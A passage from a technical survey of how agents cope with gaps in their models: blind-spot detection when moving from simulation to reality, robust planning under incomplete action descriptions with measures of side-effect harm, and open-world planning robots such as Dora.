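Nobody knows $\alpha$, $u$ and $v$ in advance, so the algorithm estimates them from the proportion of unacceptable labels in each state, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until they settle. If the expert judges the agent's actions directly, safe states never receive unacceptable labels, so the researchers can fix $v$ at 0.

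If $\alpha$ is 0.1, $u$ is 0.2 and $v$ is 0, a state with no labels has a 10% chance of being a blind spot. That chance falls to about 1% after ten acceptable labels and 0.1% after twenty, while one unacceptable label raises it to 100%. Because the algorithm estimates a single $u$ for all blind spots, it would be far too confident that states with the rarest dangers are safe. For the large white vehicle, where only one encounter in 100 is dangerous, the correct figure after twenty acceptable labels is about 8%, not 0.1%.

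The researchers next train a classifier to predict blind spots in states without labels. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier that labeled every state safe would usually be right. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples during training. They set the classifier's threshold using the 30% of the data they held back, so that the share of states it flags matches the estimated $\alpha$. In flagged states the agent asks the expert what to do, and elsewhere it follows its own policy.

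The agent asks for help instead of having its policy retrained because no single action is right for both an ambulance and a van. Without the feature that distinguishes them, a retrained agent could only choose whichever action works best on average, as with the rug that is clean only one day in ten.

### Tests on two games

In the first test, based on the game Catcher, the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit. Its state consists of the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In the modified version that represents the real world, some fruits on the right half of the screen are bad. The agent can't tell them apart from good fruits, and it loses 100 points for being directly under one.

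The second test modifies Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. In the simulator, the bird earns a reward for flying high before each pipe. In the "real" version, some pipes are made of copper and the bird loses 100 points for flying high near them, but it can't detect the material.

The expert was a program trained on the real version of each game. A strict expert accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted any action except those that lost much more reward than the best one. The table shows how well the classifier predicted blind spots in unlabeled Catcher states. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most blind spots and raises few false alarms.

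| Feedback | F1, strict expert | F1, lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, actions judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

With random states and a strict expert, the method works almost perfectly. A lenient expert leaves fewer blind spots to learn from, and the scores for random states drop to 0.700 when the expert judges actions directly and 0.833 when the agent's actions are compared with the expert's, even though comparison produces more false alarms. Demonstrations and corrections from a strict expert score only about half as high as random states, so the choice of states seems to matter more than the accuracy of the labels. A strict expert interrupts whenever the agent departs from the best action, which makes corrections much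 like demonstrations. A lenient expert lets the agent get closer to danger before stepping in, and corrections then do better than demonstrations.

The researchers also measured what happened when the agent used the classifier to ask for help. These are the results for Flappy Bird.

| Feedback | Reward, strict expert | Asked for help | Reward, lenient expert | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
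| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |

With corrections from a lenient expert, the agent asked for help 14% of the time and lost much less than an agent that never asked. But its average was still −125, far from 12.66. Each dangerous flight carried a penalty of 100, so the agent was still making the mistake regularly.

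Reviewing the demonstrations led to a worse result than never asking. The expert flies low before a copper pipe, while the agent would fly high. This difference is not yet dangerous at the start of the approach, so the review marks the agent's action as acceptable. The agent then flies high without asking and ends up in states that no demonstration covered. The unreviewed labels contained more errors, but those errors made the agent ask early enough. A better-informed label can therefore lead to more harm if it removes a warning without replacing it.

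### Do blind spots correlate with what the agent can see?

The classifier can only use features that the agent already has, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with these features. For example, a vehicle's size and color correlate with whether it is an ambulance.

Their version of Catcher has this correlation built in. Bad fruits fall only on the right, and the agent observes the fruit's position, so the classifier can learn to flag states in the right half. If bad fruits fell everywhere, the classifier would have to flag states across the whole screen or none of them. The high scores for random labels show that the method finds blind spots that follow a visible pattern, but they don't show how often real blind spots follow one.

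The strength of the correlation also determines how often an agent has to ask. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, all ambulances are large and white, and one vehicle in 20 is large and white. A car that asks about every large white vehicle will ask 50 times for every ambulance, which is worthwhile if failing to pull over is more than 50 times as bad as asking. If ambulances looked like vehicles of every kind, the car would have to ask about all 1,000, and asking would be worthwhile only if failing to pull over were more than 1,000 times as bad.

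When a visible feature matches only some of the dangerous cases, the agent misses the rest. In their next paper, the researchers consider a noisy feature that detects 30% of ambulances, and they expect their method to hand over control for those. The agent would miss the other 70% no matter how many demonstrations it saw.

Detecting unusual inputs doesn't solve the problem. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), the longer journal version of the study, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues point out that outlier detection needs the features that distinguish the unusual case, which the agent lacks.

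### Imperfect experts and imperfect agents

The journal version also drops the assumption that the expert and the agent's simulator policy are both optimal. The researchers tested all four combinations of optimal and suboptimal experts and policies in Catcher, with a lenient expert, demonstrations and 50,000 labels.

The Dawid-Skene step sorted states into safe ones and blind spots with 93% accuracy when the expert chose any acceptable action, compared with 48% when the expert always chose the best one. The optimal expert never differed from the agent on the left of the screen but sometimes did in safe states on the right, so the algorithm separated the left from everything else instead of finding the blind spots. The less consistent expert differed from the agent everywhere, so the safe states looked more alike.

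Yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were, so the agent set its alarm threshold too high and asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. Pairing a poorly trained agent with an optimal expert had the opposite effect, and the agent asked 51% of the time, often unnecessarily, and earned a reward of 53.9. In these tests, asking for help frequently protected the agent better than identifying its blind spots accurately.

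Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried two improvements. The first addresses a gap in corrections, which contain no labels beyond the point where the expert steps in. They estimated from the data where the agent would have gone next and labeled those states unacceptable too. In Catcher, this worked about as well as letting the agent run into danger uncorrected, which would be unsafe outside a game. The second improvement added corrections to a fixed set of demonstrations, which also raised the reward in both games.

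These experts were all programs, and the researchers list tests with real people and more complex states as future work. Even so, 50,000 labels is a lot for a game with one paddle and one fruit.

### When the person also has blind spots

A human helper can make systematic mistakes too. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) studies how an agent and a person can pass control to each other when neither has experience of every situation. The paper also changes the agent's limitation, so that its sensors pick up many features but it has learned to ignore those that made no difference in the simulator.

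The method first trains a program to imitate the person, which reveals the features that affect the person's choices. It keeps only those that add something beyond the features the agent already uses. If the agent and the person would act differently in a demonstration and one of these missing features is present, the method labels the state as a blind spot of the agent. If none is present, it attributes the difference to human error. To find the person's blind spots, it checks where in the simulator the imitated actions would lose a lot of reward. Two classifiers then estimate the probability that a state is a blind spot for the agent and for the person, and the agent acts unless its probability is higher.

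In the driving test, the agent had never encountered ambulances, and the person had no experience with trucks. Handing over control this way scored almost as well as the best hand-off policy, and better than either driving alone. But as the agent's blind spots became more common, even the best hand-offs scored lower, because sometimes neither driver had a safe action left.

Choosing the right features was essential. The trees were green in the simulator and red in the real world, a difference irrelevant to driving. When the researchers skipped feature selection, the program treated the red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the person control.

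The selection step also limits which side effects the method can find, because it keeps a feature only if the person responds to it. In the case of the vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair, demonstrations by people who had never thought of someone sleeping on the floor would not have revealed the hazard. The method also assumes that the agent and the person never share a blind spot. The "person" in these experiments was another trained program, so the results provide little evidence of how well real people take over at short notice.

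### Blind spot or carelessness?

An agent can act unacceptably even when no feature is missing. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, try to separate blind spots from what they call execution noise, which includes slips, poor training and forgetfulness. A missing feature requires a new sensor, while practice or reminders may be enough to fix execution noise.

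The Generative Error Model reverses the earlier setup by having an observer who knows all the features and the best policy watch someone else act. It describes the actor by the features the actor can't see and a rate of random errors, then calculates which combination best explains the observed mistakes.

In a simple grid world, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see color. Given 100 of the agent's actions, a model assigned 70% probability to the correct answer, that color was the only hidden feature. It was worse at estimating how often the agent acted randomly. Its most likely estimate was 40%, but the true rate was 10%.

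The second test used real people, who had two minutes to memorize three recipes and then prepared 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where the researchers had made the salt and sugar indistinguishable. About 24% of the actions were mistakes, including 7 percentage points due to salt and sugar. Allowing up to three hidden ingredients among 14 locations gave the model 470 possibilities. It found exactly the right pair about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. A version that assumed almost no random errors did much worse, because it attributed ordinary forgetfulness to additional blind spots.

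These are the only tests in the series with human participants, and they show that systematic mistakes can be found among many random ones. However, the observer must already have the complete list of features. A designer can therefore use the model to discover that a car doesn't detect ambulances, but only if the designer thought to include ambulances in the list.

### Robots and vehicles since 2025

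Simulators have become more realistic, but recent surveys still describe gaps between simulation and reality. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that simulated agents usually receive perfect information about the state, while real sensors miss part of it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors and then endanger people near the real robot. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, traces part of the gap to the behavior of real motors, which simulators often simplify or omit.

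Measuring the gap between simulation and reality does not show what the simulation leaves out. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the gap's size during training, but a large difference in motor behavior may matter less to bystanders than one missing feature. *Physical AI* stresses that each kind of gap needs a different remedy, so engineers have to identify which kind they have before changing anything.

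Memory can sometimes make up for a missing feature. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) studies simulators that deliberately leave out important details of a task. It shows that such a simulator can be made to match the real task if its predictions depend on the history of states, and it uses real-world data to correct the simulator. For example, if a box drags slightly on a rug, a robot without a floor sensor could detect the rug from how far the last push moved the box. This works only if the hidden feature has already affected the states the robot has observed.

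*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) tests whether memory helps shields, which are programs that block actions whose estimated risk is too high. In one benchmark, a controller steers along a runway, and the same camera reading can come from several positions that need different steering. With a shield that used only the current reading, the controller failed in 8.5% of 200 runs and got stuck in the rest, so it completed none safely. With a shield that also used past readings, it completed 53% of runs safely, failed in 25.5% and got stuck in 21.5%.

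The 2018 driving example now has its own benchmark. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates encounters with emergency vehicles to test driving systems. *Dash2Sim* (2026) does something similar for roadworks, using simulations built from dashcam videos. It also lists publicly documented failures of commercial self-driving vehicles between 2022 and 2026, including collisions and merges into oncoming traffic. Adding these scenes to a simulator fills known gaps, but someone has to notice each gap first, often after an accident.

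People may be able to name a missing feature more easily than they can label thousands of states. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person corrects a robot in ordinary language, and a program infers which features are missing from the robot's description of the task and adds them. A remark about an ambulance could then replace many interruptions. The program doesn't infer how much each feature matters, so a robot that has learned to notice the rug would still need a penalty for dirtying it.

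## How can a planner allow for gaps in its action descriptions?

Designers often know which parts of an action description are doubtful, such as whether a robot's gripper can lift heavy objects, whereas they usually don't know when they have left something like ambulances out of a simulator. A planner can account for these known doubts by looking for plans that work however they are resolved.

### Possible preconditions and effects

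An ordinary action description lists what the action needs and what it changes. An incomplete action model adds three lists to each action: facts it may need, facts it may make true, and facts it may make false. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) proposed a way to score plans under such models, and Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do developed it in a 2013 paper with the same title.

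In one example, a robot picks up light and heavy balls. The designer suspects a fault that would stop the gripper from lifting heavy ones, so she marks "the ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up. She also doesn't know whether anyone has cleaned the gripper, so she marks "the ball is dirty" as a possible effect.

Each mark turns out to be either true or false. Two marks therefore allow four complete models, and $K$ marks allow $2^K$. One of these is assumed to be the true description of the world. The designer can give each mark a weight, which is her estimate of the probability that it is true, and a mark without a weight counts as 50-50. Nguyen and colleagues treat the marks as independent, so the probability of a complete model is the product of the weights of the marks that are true in it and of 1 minus the weight of each of the others. The robustness of a plan $\pi$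 is the total probability of the complete models in which it reaches the goal:

$$R(\pi)=\sum_{D_i\,:\,\pi\text{ reaches the goal in }D_i}\Pr(D_i)$$

A doubtful entry in an action description differs from a chance outcome. If the office robot spills one cup in twenty, it will probably succeed on the next attempt. But if the gripper has the fault, it will fail on a heavy ball every time, so the plan needs another way to move the ball.

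### Eight versions of the same plan

Suppose a robot has to push a box through a door with a stiff hinge, and there is a clean rug beside the door. The robot can take two actions. Action $a_1$ sprays oil on the hinge. It possibly adds the fact $p$, "the hinge is loose", and possibly deletes the fact $r$, "the rug is clean", because oil may drip. Action $a_2$ pushes the box through the door. It adds the goal and possibly needs $p$. At the start $p$ is false and $r$ is true.

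There are three marks and so eight complete models. The table shows what happens in each if the robot sprays and then pushes.

| Oil loosens the hinge | Oil drips on the rug | Pushing needs a loose hinge | Box delivered | Rug still clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
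| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The plan fails in only two of the eight models, those where pushing needs a loose hinge and the oil doesn't loosen it. If all eight models are equally likely, the plan's robustness is 6/8 = 0.75. If the designer is 90% sure that pushing needs a loose hinge, the probability of failure rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and robustness falls to 0.55.

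The plan also ruins the rug in four of the eight models, but this doesn't affect its robustness because a clean rug is not part of the goal. Robustness would still be 0.75 even if the oil were certain to drip.

Choosing the most robust plan can even cause the harm. If the robot only pushes, it delivers the box in the four models where a stiff hinge doesn't matter, so this plan has a robustness of 0.5 and never touches the rug. A planner that maximizes robustness adds the spraying to gain another 0.25, without weighing that gain against the 50% chance of an oily rug. The ball-lifting example has the same problem, since a plan that leaves every ball dirty is as robust as one that keeps them clean.

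### When an action's preconditions are not met

The score also depends on what happens when the agent tries an action whose preconditions are not met. Under the strict rule, which comes from STRIPS, the whole plan fails. Under the generous rule, the action does nothing and the agent continues with the next one.

Nguyen and colleagues use the generous rule because it lets a planner add backup actions. In their eight-model example, the first of two actions may fail, but the second may achieve the goal by itself. The plan succeeds in six models under the generous rule and in four under the strict one. For the oil plan, both rules give 0.75, because spraying has no preconditions and nothing comes after the push. Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, use both rules. Their planner assumes that a failed action ruins the plan, which makes the causes of failure easier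 to trace. When their simulated agent acts, however, a failed action changes nothing.

The generous rule is convenient, but it leaves out the harm a failed action can cause. In the model, pushing a stuck door changes nothing. In reality, the push might crack the door, and a gripper that can't hold a heavy ball might drop it on someone's foot.

### Counting the harm

The table already contains what a planner needs in order to measure harm. For any fact worth protecting, it can add up the probabilities of the complete models in which the fact is true at the start and false at the end:

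$$H_r(\pi)=\sum_{D_i\,:\,r\text{ is true before }\pi\text{ and false after it in }D_i}\Pr(D_i)$$

For the oil plan, $H_r$ is 0.5. It is calculated in the same way as robustness, except for the test at the end. The simplest way to use it is to add $r$ to the goal, so that a plan succeeds only if the box arrives and the rug is clean. Spraying and then pushing achieves both in three of the eight models, and pushing alone does so in four, so the planner now selects pushing alone.

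The preference depends on the weight $w$ that the designer gives the drip. The oil plan achieves both aims with probability 0.75 × (1 − $w$), which exceeds 0.5 when $w$ is below one third.

Adding a clean rug to the goal makes a dirty rug exactly as bad as an undelivered box. A planner could avoid this by keeping the two scores separate and choosing the most robust plan whose $H_r$ is below some limit. Another problem is that the planner checks the rug only at the end, so a plan that soils the rug and then washes it counts as harmless. That may be fine for the rug, but it would also miss the harm to a person who slips on the oil before it is washed off.

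Setting the limit to zero amounts to planning for the worst case, which researchers have long done for MDPs with uncertain probabilities. It would forbid the oil no matter how unlikely the drip is. If the worst-case rule also covered the delivery, it couldn't help the planner choose, because both plans fail in the worst case.

The assumption of independence matters more for harm than for success. Suppose thin oil both loosens hinges and drips, while thick oil does neither, and the designer doesn't know which kind the robot carries. Robustness is still 0.75 and $H_r$ is still 0.5, but the chance of delivering the box and keeping the rug clean falls from 0.375 to 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues chose independent marks so that designers wouldn't have to describe such connections.

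An agent that can see the results of its actions can do better than either fixed plan by pushing first and using the oil only if the door doesn't open. It still delivers the box in six models, but it sprays only in the four where pushing needs a loose hinge, and the oil drips in two of those. $H_r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 with no loss of robustness, provided that the failed push does no damage.

### Warnings instead of probabilities

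Planning around doubtful descriptions predates the robustness score. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, wanted to avoid the usual assumption that an action changes only what its description lists. In their system, a planner treats any unlisted precondition or effect as possible unless the designer has ruled it out. The designer does this by stating that an action does not rely on a fact, does not make it true, or does not make it false.

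A program then goes through a plan backwards and collects four kinds of warning, which Garland and Lesh call risks. An action might undo a fact that a later step or the goal depends on. It might have an unlisted precondition that is false when the agent tries to act. It might have a listed precondition that is false according to the model. Or the plan might rely on an effect that no description lists. The last two arise only when the model contains no plan that should work. The program's running time grows in proportion to the length of the plan and the number of facts. If it finds no risks and the listed entries are correct, the plan will succeed.

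Garland and Lesh first tried this on existing test problems, but hiding even a few entries in the action descriptions from the planner made almost every plan fail. They then generated problems in which 65% to 85% of the plans that looked correct would work. In one test the planner had to order seven actions, and in the other it had to choose between two similar actions at each of ten steps.

| Plans | Success when choosing the order | Success when choosing the actions |
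|---|---|---|
| All plans | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| The half with the fewest risks | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| The tenth with the fewest risks | 87.6% | 85.4% |

Generating just two plans and choosing the one with fewer risks raised the success rate from about 75% to about 80%. The gains are modest, but they required almost no extra effort, and the designer did not have to mark anything.

For side effects, the most useful feature of this approach is that it treats unlisted effects as possible. The planner gives no warning at first about the oil that may drip on the rug, because no later step needs a clean rug. But once the designer adds a clean rug to the goal, the planner assumes that any action in the plan might dirty it unless the designer rules that out. The planner could therefore warn about dirt that nobody had thought of.

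In the rug room, however, a planner that only minimizes warnings would still cross the rug. Each push carries a warning that it might dirty the rug, so the direct route has four warnings and the detour has six. The designer has to state that pushing a box over bare floor does not dirty the rug, which removes two of the warnings on the direct route and all six on the detour. A designer who has thought about dirt can easily add this statement, but could also correct the description of the push instead.

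### The cost of counting complete models

Computing robustness exactly requires counting complete models, and their number doubles with each mark. Twenty marks give about a million models, and forty give about a trillion. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so a general shortcut is unlikely to exist.

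Suppose two actions might each add a fact that a third action needs. The plan works in three of the four complete models, just as "$x$ or $y$" is true for three of the four assignments of $x$ and $y$. A plan with many such steps that share actions with uncertain effects corresponds to a long formula with shared variables, and counting the solutions of such formulas is hard even when each part is as simple as "$x$ or $y$".

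To find robust plans, the 2013 paper translates the problem into conformant probabilistic planning, which existing planners can handle. In this kind of planning, the agent is unsure of its starting state, cannot observe anything along the way, and needs a fixed list of actions that reaches the goal with at least a given probability. The translation turns each mark into a hidden fact, such as "this oil drips", that is either true or false from the start and never changes. Each action has a separate version of its effects for every combination of true and false values for its own marks, so spraying has four versions and pushing has two. The eight complete models become eight possible starting states. A plan's robustness equals its probability of reaching the goal in the translated problem.

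In one set of tests, robots load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities. For each manufacturer, there is a 70% chance of a fault that leaves all its robots unable to lift them. With $k$ manufacturers, the best possible robustness is $1-0.7^k$, which is 0.3 for one, 0.51 for two and about 0.83 for five.

| Required robustness | One manufacturer | Two manufacturers | Five manufacturers |
|---|---|---|---|
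| 0.3 | 32 actions, 11 seconds | 36 actions, 26 seconds | 48 actions, 246 seconds |
| 0.5 | impossible | 42 actions, 42 seconds | 66 actions, 551 seconds |
| 0.8 | impossible | impossible | 66 actions, 551 seconds |
| 0.9 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

More robust plans need more actions, but the planner also added some needlessly. It used robots from all five available manufacturers to reach a robustness of 0.5, although two would have been enough. Each extra action is another chance to cause a side effect that the goal doesn't cover, such as a scratched floor.

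The second set of tests involved satellites with possibly faulty camera lenses. With five lens materials and a required robustness of 0.7, the planner found no plan in 15 minutes, although one with a robustness of 0.7075 existed. The largest of these problems had five marks and only 32 complete models, so this method is far from handling a household robot with hundreds of doubtful entries.

Later planners search for robust plans directly instead of translating the problem. Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, replaced the exact count with upper and lower bounds, which guide the search of a planner called PISA. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) reports that PISA works on much larger problems than the translation does, and that in most test domains it found better plans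 in less time than the best existing planner for such models. The paper also describes an extension that learns from records of past successful plans, so the designer has less to write.

Later work on the translated problem includes Zhang's doctoral thesis (2025), which uses counter-examples for conformant planning, with and without probabilities. In approaches of this kind, the planner proposes a plan, looks for a possible starting state in which the plan fails, and plans again with that case included. Each starting state here stands for one complete model, so a counter-example to the oil plan would be a version of the action descriptions in which the door stays shut. If the goal included keeping the rug clean, a version in which the oil drips could also be a counter-example.

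### Learning which marks are true

The agent can also resolve its uncertainty about the gaps by acting. Weber's master's thesis (2011) lists four ways an agent can deal with gaps it knows about: ignore them, plan around them, ask an expert, or learn by trial and error. Weber and Bryce's agent, Goalie, combines planning around the gaps with trial and error.

Goalie compares the state before and after each action. If the state changed, the action must have worked, so any possible precondition that was false at the time was not needed. A possible effect is real if the fact changed, and ruled out if the fact could have changed but did not. If the state did not change, either the action failed because it needed a possible precondition that was false, or it worked and its possible effects are not real. In the door example, seeing the hinge and the rug after one spray leaves only two of the eight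 complete models, which differ on whether pushing needs a loose hinge.

The plans come from a planner called DeFault, which lists the circumstances in which each fact would be false. Weber and Bryce tested it on four kinds of problem with up to 10,000 doubtful entries each. In one, an agent collects treasure across a grid of bridges, some of which may have a troll that takes everything collected so far. The troll's theft is a possible deletion, like the drip on the rug, but it matters to the planner because the treasure is the goal.

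A version of the planner that ignored possible gaps in its action descriptions solved 1,751 problems within the 20-minute time limit, while the versions that accounted for them solved between 1,005 and 1,081. The simplest version that accounted for gaps found the more robust plan 629 times, compared with 155 times for the version that ignored them. With plans that accounted for gaps, Goalie replanned less often and took fewer actions on the longer problems, although it needed up to ten times as long overall on some of the hardest ones.

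DeFault also calculates its lists for facts outside the goal. For the oil plan, the list for the rug would contain the drip, which is all the planner needs to calculate $H_r$. But when DeFault evaluates a plan, it counts only the circumstances in which an action fails or a goal is missed. Measuring harm would therefore need little extra computation, though someone would have to specify which facts matter.

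Trial and error is a worse way to learn about harm than about success. Weber and Bryce write that Goalie does not hesitate to try actions that may fail, because it has no other way of learning about them. If the oil drips, Goalie learns this by ruining the rug, which helps it in the next room but would not help if the damaged object were irreplaceable. Weber and Bryce mention that a more cautious agent could ask an expert first, but leave this for later work. *Continuous Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions* (Garland and Lesh, 2002) also extends their method to agents that act while they plan, by considering past and current sensor readings when judging a plan's risks.

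### Forgotten marks and model repair

Except for Garland and Lesh's warnings, these methods work only for gaps that someone has marked. The 2013 paper assumes that any fact missing from an action's lists has nothing to do with that action. If the designer forgets to mark that oil can drip, two marks and four complete models remain. The oil plan fails in one of the four, so its robustness is still 0.75, but its measured harm falls from 0.5 to 0. The designer could not tell from the robustness score that a mark is missing.

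Some methods try to fill in gaps that nobody marked. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses examples of people carrying out tasks to generate a set of weighted candidate models that could account for what they did. The planner then looks for a plan that works in every candidate. If there is none, it lowers the required probability of success in steps until it finds a plan. The candidates serve the same purpose as the complete models, but they are based on people's actions instead of on what a designer was unsure about.

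Examples of people doing a task can reveal harm if those people take precautions. But if everyone puts newspaper on the rug before spraying oil on a hinge, a program learning from the examples might infer that spraying requires newspaper. The agent would then protect the rug for the wrong reason, and might also put newspaper on a bare stone floor.

Model repair corrects the action descriptions themselves when they conflict with evidence. For example, a person may show that the box goes through the door even when the hinge is stiff, although the model lists a loose hinge as a definite precondition. A repair program then looks for a small change that makes the demonstration possible in the model, and in this case removes the precondition.

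The evidence a repair program receives determines which missing effects it can find. If the evidence shows only that a plan reached its goal, a program that looks for the smallest change will not add the drip, even if the robot has ruined many rugs, because the plan reaches the goal in the model with or without the drip. If the program receives a full record of the states, as Goalie does, and those states include the rug, the record shows a dirty rug where the model predicts a clean one, so the program has to add the missing effect. The 2026 program that adds features to a robot's description of its task after a person's remark addresses the case where the states leave out the rug, and the same remark could then prompt the designer to mark the drip.

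## How do agents cope with things their model never contained?

A designer can mark a drip from an oil can as a possible effect only if she suspects it. She cannot mark a door that nobody put on the map, and most planners cannot represent one because they rely on the closed-world assumption. *HTN robot planning in partially observable dynamic environments* (2010) explains that this assumption treats every fact in the modeled part of reality as known. The planner therefore treats anything it cannot derive from its stored facts as false, and a cat missing from its list of objects as nonexistent. In an open world the list may be incomplete, so the agent has to allow for objects, actions and rules it has not encountered yet.

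### Planning for people not yet found

In Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010), *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds*, a robot has to carry supplies to the end of a long hallway by a deadline and report any injured people it finds in the rooms along the way. Neither the robot nor its human commander knows how many injured people there are. If the planner assumes there are none, it has to replan often and may choose poor plans. The robot cannot search everything first, because it doesn't know how many objects there are and so can't tell when to stop. A plan with a branch for every possible discovery would be impractically large.

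They propose an open-world quantified goal, which amounts to the instruction "in every room, look for people, and report the location of each injured one". It specifies the type of place to search, the type of object to look for, the facts that would hold of such an object, the resulting goal and its reward (here 100 points), and a closure condition, in this case that the robot has looked in the room. For each room it knows of, the planner invents one injured person and plans to report them, treating them as real until the robot looks there. It then deletes the invented person and continues with what the robot found. If the robot passes an unknown doorway, the planner adds a room to the map and invents another person inside it.

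The researchers tried this on a real robot with three rooms. One room held a green box that stood for an injured person, another held a blue box that stood for a healthy one, and the third was empty. In 16 runs they varied the deadline, the cost of actions, the reward for reporting, and whether reporting was compulsory. The robot entered the first room in 12 runs and skipped it in the four where reporting was optional and earned nothing. With the short deadline it had time for only one room. Planning typically took less than a second.

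The method handles an unknown number of objects of a known kind. Somebody still had to write "human" into the goal. The planner also registers the kinds of object it needs updates on, such as doorways and boxes, and the control system forwards only those updates. Talamadupula and colleagues do this because a robot does not have the resources to watch for everything. But if the robot knocked over a vase on its way into a room, the planner would receive no report of it, even if the camera had recorded it.

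### Assumptions and explanations

In *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues describe a robot, Dora, that uses assumptions both to plan and to work out what went wrong. Dora starts in an unfamiliar office building with no map and has to find a copy of *AI Magazine*. Its planner can begin a plan with assumptions, each with a probability taken from general knowledge about buildings. In one run, the planner assumed that an unexplored spot led to a meeting room (probability 0.304) and that the meeting room contained the magazine (0.8), then planned to go there and search. The plan works if both assumptions are true, which has a probability of 0.304 × 0.8 ≈ 0.243.

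To choose between plans, the planner minimizes

$$c(\pi)=\sum_i c(a_i)+\Big(1-\prod_i\rho(a_i)\Big)R,$$

where $c(a_i)$ is the cost of each step, $\rho(a_i)$ its probability of success and $R$ the reward for reaching the goal. With a reward of 1,000, for example, the plan above scores 207 + 0.757 × 1,000 ≈ 964. Dora could also search the room it starts in, which has a 24% chance of being a meeting room. That saves the move but has only a 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.192 chance of success, so it scores 205 + 808 = 1,013 and the planner sends Dora exploring.

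If no remaining plan is likely enough to work, Dora declares failure and tries to explain it. The planner takes the actions Dora carried out and looks for new assumptions that, if placed before those actions, would have led it to predict what Dora saw. At this stage it can use more detailed action descriptions that include ways of failing, which would make ordinary planning too slow. The planner must assign the magazine some location, so it can't explain the failure just by dropping the assumption that the magazine was in the room. In one run, it assumed that meeting rooms usually have containers, that containers may hold magazines, that this room had a container and that the magazine was inside. Dora then looked for a person and asked about each assumption.

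In tests, Dora found the magazine in 11 of 21 searches, taking about 22 minutes on average. Of the ten failures, two were caused by flat batteries, five were timeouts during planning, and three came from perception errors. Hanheide and colleagues applied the explanation method to the three perception failures and to seven searches in which they had hidden the magazine. The method found an explanation for nine of these ten searches, but some explanations were plausible but wrong. In one search, Dora had failed to enter the office where the magazine lay, and the planner concluded that the magazine must be in a container in the meeting room.

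For side effects, the method's main limit is how it selects what to explain. Hanheide and colleagues define a surprise as any observed fact that the planner didn't expect. They discard every surprise that doesn't break a precondition of a later action in the plan, since finding a box of cornflakes in an office, for example, doesn't help to explain a missing magazine. A vase that Dora had broken would be a surprise, but the method would discard it too.

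### Repairing the model

Dora's method is one version of a general loop in which the agent predicts the result of its action, compares the prediction with what it observes, and treats a mismatch as a sign that the model is wrong. The agent then looks for the smallest or most likely change to the model that would explain the observation, and replans.

Suppose somebody has left a potted plant on the third square of the lower row in the rug room. The robot pushes the box to the second square and then tries to push it to the third, but the box doesn't move. At least three changes to the model could explain this: pushes to the right never work, pushes sometimes fail, or something blocks the third square. The first push to the right succeeded, which rules out the first explanation. The robot pushes again to distinguish between the other two, and the box still doesn't move. If pushes failed by chance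 one time in ten, two failures in a row would happen 1 time in 100, so the robot concludes that the square is blocked. This changes the model in only one place. The robot then pushes the box back to the start and takes the detour, which brings the total to 10 pushes.

The loop worked well, but it did not account for the plant. The second push was a sensible test of the model, but it may also have crushed the plant. If the plant had toppled out of the way, the box would have moved and the robot would have concluded that pushes sometimes fail. Its model would still not have included the broken plant.

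Researchers have built this kind of loop mostly for games. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes an agent that plays Monopoly while the evaluators change the rules. One component detects and characterizes the change and adds new actions, effects or states to a knowledge base, and the planner then replans. According to *NovelGym* (2024), which presents a testbed for agents that combine planning and learning, the model-based system HYDRA, by Stern and colleagues, uses a general-purpose planner to play Angry Birds.

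### Learning a new skill or a new set of rules

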